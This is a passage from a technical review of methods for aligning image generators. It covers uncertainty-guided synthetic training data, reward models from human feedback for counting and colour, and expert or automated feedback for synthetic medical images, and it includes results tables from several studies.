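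The prompt matters even more. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced the class names with two- or three-sentence descriptions of real training photographs, newer models became much more useful, although texture barely improved. So these models can produce more of the variety than they do when given only a class name. But the descriptions came from the photographs that the generated images were meant to replace.

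### Satellite images: a weaker case than it looks

Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, add human judgement to the comparison. Their task is to label every pixel of a satellite image as one of seven kinds of land cover. They trained six standard networks on each set of images and averaged the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale up to 100. They also computed FID, and asked 88 people, among other tasks, to rate the realism of individual images from 1 to 5. These are the results on one test set of real images from Türkiye:

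| Training images | FID | Realism rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.09 | 3.54 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN3, a varied selection | 16.68 | 3.28 | 74.8 |
| StyleGAN3, all | 16.85 | 3.43 | 73.2 |
| U-Net GAN | 72.23 | 2.96 | 54.3 |
| Real plus U-Net GAN | 21.27 | 3.25 | 77.6 |
| Real plus StyleGAN3 | 12.12 | 3.49 | 77.7 |

Çağlar and Temizel conclude that neither FID nor human ratings reliably track usefulness, but two of their main comparisons only weakly support this. Adding the U-Net GAN's images to the real ones worsened FID and raised F1 by 1.1 points, but it also doubled the number of training images. Their evidence against human ratings is that people found images of South Korea more realistic than images of California and Nevada, while F1 was lower for South Korea. But both sets are real photographs that were used to test networks trained on European images. The result therefore shows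 that these networks do worse on South Korea, and doesn't show whether realistic images are better to train on.

Among the four sets used alone, ranking by FID matches the order of their results. Ranking by human ratings reverses one pair. People rated the varied selection, which contains 100,000 of the 300,000 StyleGAN3 images, as less realistic than the full set, but it gave a better result.

The last two rows are better evidence for their conclusion. The two generators' image sets differ by about 19 points when used alone but are practically level when added to real images, even though the StyleGAN3 set is nearly four times as large. As with BigGAN-deep, a set's usefulness on its own is a poor guide to its usefulness as a supplement.

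### Using the classifier's uncertainty as a reward

If the aim is a better classifier, the classifier itself can indicate which pictures would help. A picture that it already labels with 99 per cent confidence will teach it very little. One that leaves it torn between "cup" and "bowl" will teach it more, provided that the picture really does show a cup. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

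$$H(x)=-\sum_y f(y|x)\,\log f(y|x)$$

where $f(y|x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ for picture $x$. With two possible classes, a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06 nats and an even split 0.69.

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, steer a diffusion model with this quantity. At every denoising step, the program makes a rough guess at the finished picture and shows it to the classifier. It then adjusts the noisy picture in the direction

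$$\nabla_x\log p(x)+\gamma\,\nabla_x\log p(y|x)+\omega\,\nabla_x H(x)$$

The first term keeps the picture plausible, the second keeps it in the requested class, and the third makes it harder for the classifier. The generator doesn't change. Exact steering would sample from the reward-tilted distribution of the previous section, with entropy as the reward and $\beta=1/\omega$.

They tried this on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have 1,280 photographs and others only five. They trained a first classifier on the real photographs, generated enough pictures to bring every class up to 1,300, and then trained a new classifier on all the pictures, with each batch half real and half generated. When the generator was given only prompts, it drew the plant for "sorrel", which in ImageNet is a horse, and it tended to make drawings of toucans where ImageNet has photographs. So they also gave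 it a random real photograph of the class, with parts of the photograph's encoding blanked out at random to preserve variety.

Besides entropy, they tested two other rewards. Loss is high when the classifier gives little probability to the correct class. Hardness is high when a picture lies far from the average of its class in the classifier's features. These are the results on real validation photographs, where coverage is the share of real pictures that have at least one generated picture close by:

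| Reward | FID | Coverage | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rarest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.63 | 0.722 | 60.16% | 54.79% |
| Hardness | 10.84 | 0.820 | 57.7% | 56.57% |
| Loss | 18.48 | 0.639 | 62.19% | 54.78% |
| Entropy | 21.36 | 0.614 | 65.7% | 57.7% |

Over all classes, the classifier performed better when the FID was worse. Choosing the reward by FID would have selected the only one that made the classifier worse overall.

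Higher coverage also goes with a worse classifier, which seems to contradict the points above about variety. This is probably again because the generated pictures supplement real ones. Low coverage means that many real photographs have no generated picture nearby, but the generated pictures can still differ widely from one another. The steered jack-o'-lanterns, for instance, included blue and white pumpkins. Such pictures add little to coverage, but they may be what the real training set lacks.

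This is alignment rather than general improvement by the previous section's working test, because an unusual pumpkin that confuses a classifier is a poor choice for most people who ask for a picture of a pumpkin. On a third dataset, which groups objects by their surroundings, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 32.66 per cent with prompts alone to 49.20 per cent with entropy steering and real example photographs. Average accuracy fell from 86.02 to 85.31 per cent, a difference within the noise.

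### Rewards that change as the classifier learns

A classifier becomes uncertain about different images as it trains, so *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) repeats the process throughout training. The classifier starts on an ordinary generated set. Whenever its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving, the program generates a new batch of images that the current classifier is uncertain about, adds them to the set and resumes training. The training set contains no real photographs. For "school bus", the early batches had unusual colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

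In a controlled test on 100 ImageNet classes, with the same number of pictures and training steps, steering raised accuracy from 61.58 to 68.04 per cent. Adding pictures in stages without steering gave almost no benefit over making them all at the start, so the gain comes from the entropy term. On all 1,000 classes, 640,000 steered pictures gave 47.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 45.6 per cent for 13 million ordinary ones. Each steered picture takes 1.82 times as long to generate, but only a twentieth as many are needed.

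Too much steering lowers accuracy. In the 100-class test, accuracy peaked at $\omega=0.05$ and had fallen to 66.88 per cent by 0.07. This is a mild case of reward hacking. The classifier can be uncertain about a picture because it shows an instructive example of a cup or because it is an unidentifiable smear, and entropy is high in both cases. The researchers suspect that harmful outliers like the smear cause the fall. They see the same pattern when they generate a large pool and keep only the most uncertain pictures, and their mathematical model of a simple classifier also predicts it.

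Classifiers trained on real photographs still score much higher on ordinary tests. On the full ImageNet, the best result for deliberate practice was 55.1 per cent with 9.1 million generated pictures, against 82.6 per cent with 1.3 million real ones. On artworks and other renditions of the same objects, however, training on generated pictures gave the better result, 57.2 per cent against 44.6, probably because web-trained generators have seen many more drawings than ImageNet contains. Steering also can't make a generator draw concepts that are beyond its ability. Fan and colleagues blame such missing concepts for most of the shortfall they found in classifiers trained on generated images.

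### Why human liking is the wrong reward here

A reward for human liking scores each picture separately, but usefulness for training depends on the whole set. The thousandth attractive, centred picture of a golden retriever is as likeable as the first, but it teaches a classifier almost nothing. Entropy also scores each picture separately, but the score falls as the classifier learns, so a kind of picture stops earning a reward once the classifier classifies it reliably. A fixed score for liking does not fall this way, and training on it shifts the generator towards whatever people like best. A KL penalty limits how far the generator shifts but does not change the direction.

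The experiments with guidance support the same conclusion. Stronger guidance raises scores from learned predictors of human preference, as the first section described, but it reduced Stable Diffusion's value as a source of training data by about a third. The satellite study adds a little evidence, since people gave the more useful selection of StyleGAN3 images the lower rating. It also shows how much people's preferences depend on the question they are asked. When people saw a land-cover map and chose which of three generators had rendered it best, they picked one version of Stable Diffusion most often, yet its images received the lowest realism ratings of all when people saw them one at a time.

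This argument is partly an inference, because none of these studies compared one generator's pictures as training data before and after tuning it on human preferences. The models that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested differ in size, training data and design as well as in how attractive their pictures are, so the fall from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image can't be attributed to preference tuning alone. I guess that tuning does harm when generated pictures replace real ones and much less when they supplement them, given that BigGAN-deep's most uniform pictures were its best supplement.

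People can still help by checking labels. A person who knows that "sorrel" should be a horse can remove images of the plant, which a reward for uncertainty might favour. They only need to check whether the image shows the right thing, so an ugly, badly lit image of a horse should pass.

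## Getting the number and colour of objects right

One of the simplest things to ask a person is whether a picture shows the right thing. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to tune a text-to-image model on that judgement. The researchers used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and chose prompts with a clear right answer, such as "four dogs", "a green colored dog" or "two blue dogs in the forest".

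About 2,700 prompts combined everyday objects with nine colours, eight backgrounds and numbers from one to six. The model generated 27,528 pictures from them. Two people labelled the pictures, viewing three for the same prompt at a time. They marked each one good or bad based only on whether it matched the prompt, or skipped it if they couldn't tell.

| What the prompt specifies | Pictures | Good | Bad | Skipped |
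|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| A combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

Lee and colleagues balanced the labels, so these may not be the model's exact success rates, but the gap between number and colour is large.

### Training the reward model

The labels cover only pictures that already exist. To score new ones, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on top of CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when the text fits the picture. A small network takes the embeddings of a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$ and returns a score $r(x,c)$ between 0 and 1. Its training minimises

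$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-r(x,c))^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\left[-\log\frac{e^{r(x,c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,c_j)/T}}\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a good picture and 0 for a bad one. The squared error makes the score imitate the labels.

The part after $\lambda$ is an extra task that uses only the good pictures. For a good picture of a red dog, a program writes false prompts such as "blue dog" and "green dog", and the reward model has to give the true prompt the highest score in the list $c_j$. The constant $T$ sets how sharply differences in score count, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole task (the paper uses $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$). One label thus teaches the reward model that the picture suits its own prompt and would be wrong for several others.

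The reward model was more accurate than CLIP's similarity score at predicting which of two new pictures people would prefer, and the guessing task improved its accuracy. For prompts with objects that were not in the labelled set, it was right about 80 per cent of the time.

### Reward-weighted likelihood

The last stage tunes the generator itself by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{model}}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x|c)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x|c)\big]$$

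$D_{\text{model}}$ contains about 23,000 labelled pictures and 16,000 more that only the reward model had scored, all generated by the original model. As in ordinary likelihood training, the generator learns to make each picture more probable for its prompt, but each picture's loss is multiplied by its reward. A picture that scores 1 counts fully and one that scores 0 is ignored, so training never pushes the generator away from bad pictures. In practice, the squared denoising error replaces $-\log p_\theta$.

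$D_{\text{pre}}$ contains 625,000 captioned pictures from the web, and training on them is meant to preserve what the generator learned about pictures in general. Here $\beta$ is the weight on this second dataset rather than on KL distance. The dataset isn't a neutral anchor to the base model, because an automatic predictor of beauty selected its pictures.

With the reward term alone, the ideal generator for each prompt would be

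$$p(x|c)\propto r(x,c)\,p_{\text{base}}(x|c)$$

which resembles the reward-tilted distribution from earlier, except that the reward multiplies the base model's probabilities directly instead of through an exponential. Suppose a third of the pictures for "four dogs" are right, and the reward model gives 0.9 to right ones and 0.1 to wrong ones. The right ones then get nine times the weight, and their share rises to 82 per cent. A prompt whose pictures nearly all fail adds little to the loss, so the generator learns least where it is worst.

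Lee and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to work better because it would score new images as the model changes, but they left it for later because they considered it harder to tune. Others have since used reinforcement learning with an automatic object checker providing the reward. Pathologists have applied Lee and colleagues' loss to synthetic medical images.

Removing parts of the training data shows what each part does. FID here compares the model's pictures with about 40,000 captioned photographs:

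| Tuned on | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled pictures | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled pictures | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Labelled, unlabelled and web pictures | 16.76 | 0.79 |

The web pictures reversed much of the worsening in FID but did not change the reward, so the reward alone would not have shown any difference between the last two models.

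### What the "47% improvement" measures

The average reward comes from the same reward model that guided the training, so the human evaluation is better evidence. It used 120 prompts, half with objects absent from the labelled set. For each prompt, nine raters saw four pictures from the original model and four from the tuned one, without knowing which was which. They chose the set that matched the prompt better and the set with better image quality, which Lee and colleagues call fidelity, and could declare a tie on either question. A model clearly won a prompt if at least seven of the nine raters chose its pictures.

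On matching, the tuned model clearly won 50 per cent of the prompts, the original model clearly won about 3 per cent, and neither clearly won the rest. Lee and colleagues give the gain in their introduction as "up to 47%", which appears to be the difference between the two models' wins, since they subtract in this way in another comparison. It doesn't mean that 47 per cent more pictures had the right number of dogs.

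The original model had clearly better image quality on 15 per cent of the prompts, and the tuned model on 10 per cent. This loss is small, and it looks even smaller in the average votes. For number prompts with familiar objects, raters on average preferred the tuned model's quality 42.2 per cent of the time and the original's 37.2 per cent, with a very wide spread. The tuned model's worse FID is stronger evidence of a loss, as is a comparison with simply picking the best pictures.

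For that comparison, the original model drew 16 pictures for each prompt and the reward model picked the best four. The picked pictures matched the prompt clearly better than four random ones on 46 per cent of prompts, with no loss of quality. Compared with the tuned model's pictures, they matched clearly better on 10 per cent of prompts and clearly worse on 20 per cent, but their quality was clearly better on 20 per cent and clearly worse on 3 per cent. Picking therefore achieved most of the gain in matching without the loss of quality, though it takes 16 pictures to get four. The tuned model's clearest advantage was in drawing the right number of unfamiliar objects, where raters on average preferred its match to the prompt 53.3 per cent of the time, against 27.2 per cent for the picked pictures.

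### Matching the prompt and looking good

These results show that prompt fidelity and image quality are separate properties. Picking improved the match to the prompt and didn't change quality, whereas tuning improved the match further but made quality worse. The loss in quality came from retraining the generator, so an image with the correct count doesn't have to look worse.

A likely reason is that the labellers mainly judged whether a picture matched its prompt. They labelled a garish picture of exactly four dogs "good", so the reward did not discourage garish colours. Lee and colleagues found that the tuned model produced oversaturated, unphotographic pictures for some prompts, and they suspect that similar pictures had scored highly in the training set. The model also sometimes duplicated objects or drew less varied pictures for the same prompt. Because of this loss of variety, the change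 counts as alignment by the working test used earlier.

*Towards Better Alignment* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific way in which models lose variety. Pictures of a bear washing dishes, for example, are mostly cartoons in the training data, so a model's cartoon attempts tend to match the prompt better than its photographic ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards the cartoon style along with the match, and the tuned model may end up drawing only cartoons. The paper proposes starting several pictures from the same half-denoised image and comparing those. These pictures already share a style, so any difference in reward must come from something else. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) applies the same idea to training on pairs of better and worse pictures. It creates a corrected version of each bad picture, so that the two differ much more in the objects the prompt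 mentions than in the background.

Evaluators now often ask about prompt match and image quality separately. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) only needed to know whether pictures matched their prompts, but they also asked about quality to help raters keep the two apart.

### Better captions instead of a reward

The competing approach is to fix the training data. Models learn what "four" means from captions, and people who caption pictures on the web rarely count what is in them. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on its DALL-E 3 generator by Betker, Goh and colleagues, lists what such captions tend to leave out: the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, background objects and any visible text. Some captions are useless, such as one for a picture of a bathtub that gave a plumbing shop's web address and a joke about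 whether somebody had finished.

Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions and used it to caption the whole training set. To measure the effect, they trained three identical diffusion models on the same pictures, without using a reward. One used the original captions, one used 95 per cent short synthetic captions, and one used 95 per cent detailed synthetic captions. They then scored 50,000 pictures from each model by CLIP similarity. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first model when tested on the original captions, and markedly higher when tested on detailed ones.

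The full DALL-E 3 system, also trained on 95 per cent synthetic captions, did much better than its rivals:

| Test | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, prompts lengthened by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Colours on the right objects | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

DrawBench is a set of difficult prompts, and the language model GPT-4 lengthened them because a generator trained on long captions works best with long prompts. Human raters also compared DALL-E 3 with Midjourney 5.2. DALL-E 3 led by 258 Elo points on following the prompt, 43 on style and 22 on coherence, so there was no sign that following prompts more closely had reduced image quality.

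Not all of this comes from captions. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements they couldn't test separately, and the paper leaves out how they trained it, so a reward may have played a part. The paper also gives no usable score for counting, because the DrawBench judge, a version of GPT-4 that can look at pictures, did no better than chance on counting.

### Which failures each remedy reaches

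More detailed captions can address failures caused by missing information. Colour is the clearest case. A person who captions a photograph of a red cup often just writes "cup", and a captioning program can add the colour to the captions of millions of such pictures. No one has to think of the prompts in advance, whereas Lee and colleagues' labels covered only number, colour and background. But the generator also learns the captioner's mistakes. DALL-E 3 was unreliable at phrases like "to the left of" because its captioner was, and it drew the wrong plants because its captions contained made-up species names.

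Training with a reward requires only a person who can recognise a correct image and a base model that sometimes produces one. People can easily tell left from right, so a reward could in principle have fixed the placement of objects where the captions failed. The method also suits small numbers of objects, because the original Stable Diffusion already got many of them right. On number prompts with familiar objects, raters on average preferred the tuned model's image as the better match to the prompt 69.4 per cent of the time, and the original's 11.7 per cent.

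Both remedies are less reliable when the judge can't count. A generator can't learn what four cups look like from the caption "several cups". Lee and colleagues' reward model uses CLIP to process each picture, and CLIP counts poorly, as Yue and Vance (2026) point out in *Same Layout, Different Count*. People also struggle to count when there are many objects. In Yue and Vance's study, the first two people to count the objects in each generated picture agreed on only 50 to 82 per cent of pictures.

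A different problem appears past about ten objects. Yue and Vance generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, keeping the starting noise the same and changing only the number in the prompt, for example from twelve to twenty-five. The layout mostly stayed the same, while the count changed about as much as it would have with fresh noise, and in no consistent direction. Neither strengthening the number word nor tuning the model on pictures with counted crowds, the most direct form of the better-data remedy, gave the change in count a clear direction.

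Yue and Vance did improve the count by hiding a noisy grid with the right number of objects in the starting noise. People found the requested number in 59 per cent of these pictures, against 4 per cent with the prompt alone. A shop that needs 24 cups in a picture is therefore more likely to get them with a planned layout than with either remedy, at least with this model.

### How well models count now

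Recent models get the number and colour of objects right on most simple prompts. GenEval, the most common test, includes prompts for two to four objects of one kind. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) lists Qwen-Image at 0.89 for counting, 0.88 for colours and 0.76 for position. Position scores used to be much lower. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists FLUX.1 Dev at 0.22 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.34, compared with 0.85 for its own model.

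GenEval's automatic checker now understates how good the models are. In human ratings reported by Kamath and colleagues, scores rose from 42.5 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 96.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with rewritten prompts. The checker gave the Google model only 82.1 per cent. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the checker had failed and judged 190 correct. A generator tuned against such a checker would lose reward for many correct pictures.

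Models still often fail when a prompt combines several requirements. Kamath and colleagues' replacement test includes prompts like "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants", and the best of eight models got everything right in 35.8 per cent of pictures. This is partly because errors compound. A model that got each of ten elements right 90 per cent of the time, independently, would get all ten right 35 per cent of the time. But counting was also among the weakest skills, along with spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing".

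Accuracy falls quickly as the number of objects grows. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026) tested pictures for teaching early arithmetic, where one extra apple teaches the wrong sum. Several of the stronger models were around 50 per cent accurate with one to five objects, but only 20–25 per cent accurate with six to ten. In a sample of errors, 90.4 per cent involved a wrong quantity.

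When prompts asked for 12 to 30 objects, Yue and Vance's human counters found that Qwen-Image drew the exact number in 21 per cent of pictures, FLUX.2 klein in 13 per cent, and three older models in 4 per cent or fewer. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein tended to draw more objects when the prompt asked for more, up to about 25. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on numbers up to 100 and found all of them weak above 50, though the OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025.

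*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer commercial models on deliberately extreme prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. On prompts about quantity and precision, Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement 17.1 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so 13.2 per cent of the time. When a language model rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's success rate rose to 24.3 per cent.

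GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture, reached 40.8 per cent. Code can repeat an object exactly 23 times, which denoising has no simple way to do. Astra's pictures were the most accurate but not the most attractive, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for looks against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Across models, accuracy and looks still tend to rise together. GenOlympiad scores correlate strongly with public leaderboards where people vote for the picture they prefer, although Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator on GenOlympiad, ranks only in the middle of those leaderboards.

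## Synthetic medical images

A generated image of a blood cell can contain an error as serious as showing five cups instead of four, but only a specialist would notice it. Researchers generate medical images mainly to train programs that help with diagnosis, because privacy rules restrict the sharing of patients' images, experts' time is expensive, and some diseases are so rare that few images of them exist. Images used for training must match their labels. For example, an image labelled "basophil" (a type of white blood cell) must show the features pathologists use to recognise one, or the program will learn the wrong features.

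### Cells that look real and are biologically wrong

In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) generated images of bone marrow cells, which pathologists sort by type when they diagnose blood cancers. They had 128 training images of each of 16 cell types, all 64 by 64 pixels. A latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, produced attractive cells, but most weren't the requested type. Stable Diffusion, tuned on the same images, produced cells in an artistic style, and an expert couldn't identify them as realistic bone marrow. An ordinary diffusion model that takes a cell type instead of a text prompt did better, so they used that.

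Its cells still contained many biological errors. The pathologist judged the cells on seven criteria, including the shape of the nucleus, the texture of the DNA inside it and the granules around it. A band neutrophil has a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, while a segmented neutrophil's nucleus has several lobes. DNA looks dense and clumped in lymphocytes but fine and diffuse in myeloid cells. Eosinophils have large orange-pink granules, and basophils have large dark purple ones.

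A layperson can't see these errors because the features are wrong only in combination with the image's label. Orange-pink granules, for example, are normal in an eosinophil but wrong in a basophil. These errors also don't show up in the usual scores. Sun and colleagues show eight implausible cells that each scored well on precision and fidelity.

### Learning a pathologist's judgement

They tuned the generator in three steps:

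1. A pathologist looked at 3,936 generated cells and rejected any that broke at least one criterion. Only 1,484 passed, or 38 per cent, and among basophils only 29 of 214 did.
2. A reward model learned to predict from an image and its cell type whether the pathologist would find it plausible. It also trained on real images with randomly reassigned types, so that it would recognise a perfectly good cell with the wrong label.
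3. The generator trained on its own cells with the reward-weighted loss from the previous section, using predicted plausibility as the weight, and continued to train on real images. (The paper's formulas code "implausible" as 1, so a reader has to reverse the sign.)

An expert then judged 400 new cell images from the original generator and 400 from the tuned one. The share of plausible cells rose from 21 to 75 per cent, and it rose for every cell type. All 25 basophils were judged plausible, up from 4, but only 10 of 25 monocytes were, up from 3.

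The starting figure of 21 per cent is odd, because the same generator had scored 38 per cent during the labelling. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large drop across 400 cells, so the judging was probably stricter the second time. This change would matter less if the expert didn't know which generator had made each cell, but the paper doesn't mention blinding. Even measured against 38 per cent, the pass rate nearly doubled.

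The pass rate mainly shows that the generator learned the judgement on which it was tuned. A better test is whether its cells can train a classifier that works on real ones. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on 128 images of each type and tested them on 512 real images. In this table, F1 describes the classifier, and the other scores compare the generated images with real ones:

| Training images | Classifier F1 | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
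|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no feedback | 60.33 | 68.06 | 52.00 | 56.98 |
| Generated, automatic feedback | 63.47 | 74.80 | 43.90 | 61.33 |
| Generated, pathologist's feedback | 75.80 | 81.01 | 56.74 | 84.57 |
| Real | 79.03 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The pathologist's feedback closed more than four fifths of the gap between generated and real training images. The automatic feedback used a second classifier to steer the generator towards cells that the classifier assigned to the requested type. This helped much less and reduced recall, probably because the most typical cells are the easiest to classify. The pathologist also had knowledge from outside the original training images, which were the second classifier's only source of information about cell types.

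### Why quality and alignment improved together

Lee and colleagues' tuning reduced image quality somewhat, but here every score improved. I think this is mainly because the two generators started with different problems.

Even a perfect copy of the real photographs would mostly have failed the shop owner. But nearly all real photographs of basophils show plausible basophils, so a generator that copied them perfectly wouldn't need a reward. The cell generator failed because 128 examples of each type were too few to learn from. Making its implausible cells rarer therefore moves its output closer to the real images, which raises precision. Recall and coverage can rise too, because more of the generated cells are close to real ones.

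The judges also had different instructions. Lee and colleagues' labellers judged only whether an image matched its prompt, but a pathologist also rejects a cell with the wrong colour or texture. A reward that covers both content and appearance is less likely to make the images look worse.

Most of this is general quality improvement under the working test from earlier, because hardly anyone needs an image of a basophil with the wrong granules. The pathologist supplied knowledge that the model might otherwise have learned from a much larger set of real images.

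One part of the experiment added a distinction that the original labels lacked. The training data put band and segmented neutrophils in one class, although a high share of band neutrophils can indicate an acute infection. Even a generator that reproduced that data perfectly couldn't have produced one kind on request. After the pathologist labelled the two kinds separately, the tuned generator could draw either, with a classification accuracy of 71.88 per cent, which is modest for a choice between two options.

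The study was also small. The labels reflect one pathologist's judgement, the images are tiny, and all the slides came from one medical centre. Those slides showed normal marrow, so we can't tell from the results whether the method works for cancerous cells.

### Replacing the pathologist's labels

Labelling thousands of cells takes a specialist a lot of time, although Sun and colleagues found that a tenth of the labels was enough to help noticeably. Later projects have tried to get more from each hour of expert work, or to train models without it.

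Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Approved*, asked a dermatologist to write checklists for 20 skin conditions, covering the lesion's location, type, shape or size, colour and texture. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, checked generated images against these lists so the doctor didn't have to label thousands of them. The generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, turned a partly noised photograph of one disease into an image of another, keeping the body part but changing the lesion.

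They compared two ways of using the judgements. One was the reward-weighted method. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the better image of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the starting model. The classifier in this table, a small network called ResNet18, trained on 3,100 real photographs plus the generated images, and experts checked 200 images from each method against the lists:

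| Added to the real photographs | Accuracy on real photographs | Images meeting at least 3 of 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.31% | n/a |
| Images generated from text | 25.57% | 2.0% |
| Converted photographs, no feedback | 31.45% | 18.5% |
| Converted photographs, reward-weighted | 33.49% | 38.9% |
| Converted photographs, DPO | 38.33% | 55.5% |

Images generated from text made the classifier worse, which fits with how rarely they met the criteria. The best result was 9.02 points higher than with real photographs alone, but 2.14 of those points came from converting photographs without any feedback. With a stronger classifier, the total gain was 5.12 points. FID also improved, as in the bone marrow study.

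Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because it needs no reward model, which is hard to train on few examples. DPO may also have done better because, unlike reward-weighting, it pushes the generator away from bad images.

Accuracy fell from 38.33 to 32.83 per cent when a single sentence per disease replaced the five-part checklists. A general verdict doesn't identify what the generator should fix. *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (2026) makes a similar argument against single scores and proposes a reward built from separately checked parts.

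Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, went further by using no human judgements during training. Language models wrote a description of each real image and a checklist for each disease. MedSigLIP, a network that compares medical images with text, then scored the generated images on their match to the description, their match to the checklist, how clearly they showed the right diagnosis, and their similarity to a real image. Because the whole score is differentiable, the training program can calculate how each small change to the generator would affect the score, and adjust the generator directly.

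They tested this on skin photographs, chest X-rays, breast tissue and photographs of the retina. Adding the generated images to real ones gave these classification accuracies:

| Images | Strongest method without a reward | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| Breast tissue | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Retina | 79.1% | 80.1% |

Only the gain for breast tissue is large. On the chest X-rays and retina photographs, the difference is about two test images. In a blinded test, two physicians ranked chest X-rays from several methods and put CRAFT's first in 67 per cent of 100 cases. The tuning therefore changed the physicians' opinion of the X-rays more than it changed the classifier's results.

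Better descriptions account for some of CRAFT's improvement, as better captions did for DALL-E 3. Using the detailed descriptions as prompts produced between a fifth and a third of the total gain on Chung and colleagues' own alignment score, and the reward produced the rest. After tuning, 49 to 77 per cent of generated images, depending on the dataset, still scored below the threshold the researchers had set, compared with a quarter of real images.

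### Whose disease the image shows

A single checklist for a disease may not suit every patient. Psoriasis often looks salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked physicians which of two images better showed a stated disease in a stated group of patients. For "Age above 75, Demented", the physicians preferred brain scans with a shrunken cortex and wider grooves over scans that had the right label but lacked those signs.

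The generator learned from these choices through a version of DPO. Training also included rare groups more often and pushed the generator to keep classes distinct. The aim was a classifier that works about equally well for everyone, so the main results are gaps between groups, where smaller is better. For skin disease, the demographic parity gap, which measures how much a classifier's predictions differ between skin tones, was 18.22 with real photographs. Adding images from ordinary Stable Diffusion widened it to 25.04, while FairGen's images narrowed it to 4.51 and kept accuracy competitive. For chest X-rays, a standard measure of how well the classifier separates cases rose from 0.71 to 0.74 for men. For women, it was 0.76 before the change.

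It isn't clear how much of this came from the physicians' choices. Li and colleagues changed how they trained the generator, but they also trained the classifier with more emphasis on groups on which it did badly, and that alone can narrow the gaps.

They also ran a blinded check with 20 pairs for each kind of image, in which an expert chose whether a real or a generated image better showed the disease. The expert chose the generated image in 17 pairs for skin, 11 for chest X-rays and 5 for brain scans. They treat the skin result as support for the method, and it shows that the disease was recognisable. But the expert may have preferred the generated skin images because they showed textbook cases. Real patients often have faint or untypical signs, and a classifier needs to be trained on those too. Chung and colleagues regard exaggerated disease as a common failure of synthetic images, which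 is why their reward includes similarity to a real image.

### Looking plausible and carrying the label

The clearest evidence that these two properties are separate comes from a general-purpose generator with no medical tuning. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used Google's Nano Banana to make several kinds of medical image. One set was ultrasound scans of the carotid artery in the neck, made to show people with different body mass indexes. In expert review, these scans averaged 4.00 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, where 4 means "highly plausible".

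The reviewers also saw 50 pairs of scans and had to say which scan in each pair belonged to the heavier person. They got 18 right and 16 wrong, and couldn't tell in the other 16. Their answers were right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The scans looked like real ultrasound but didn't consistently show the difference indicated by their labels.

Two other sets of ultrasound images looked less plausible but carried their labels better:

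| Intended label | Plausibility (out of 5) | How well the expert could read the label |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 4.00 | 52.9% of answered pairs |
| Age | 3.82 | 66.7% of answered pairs |
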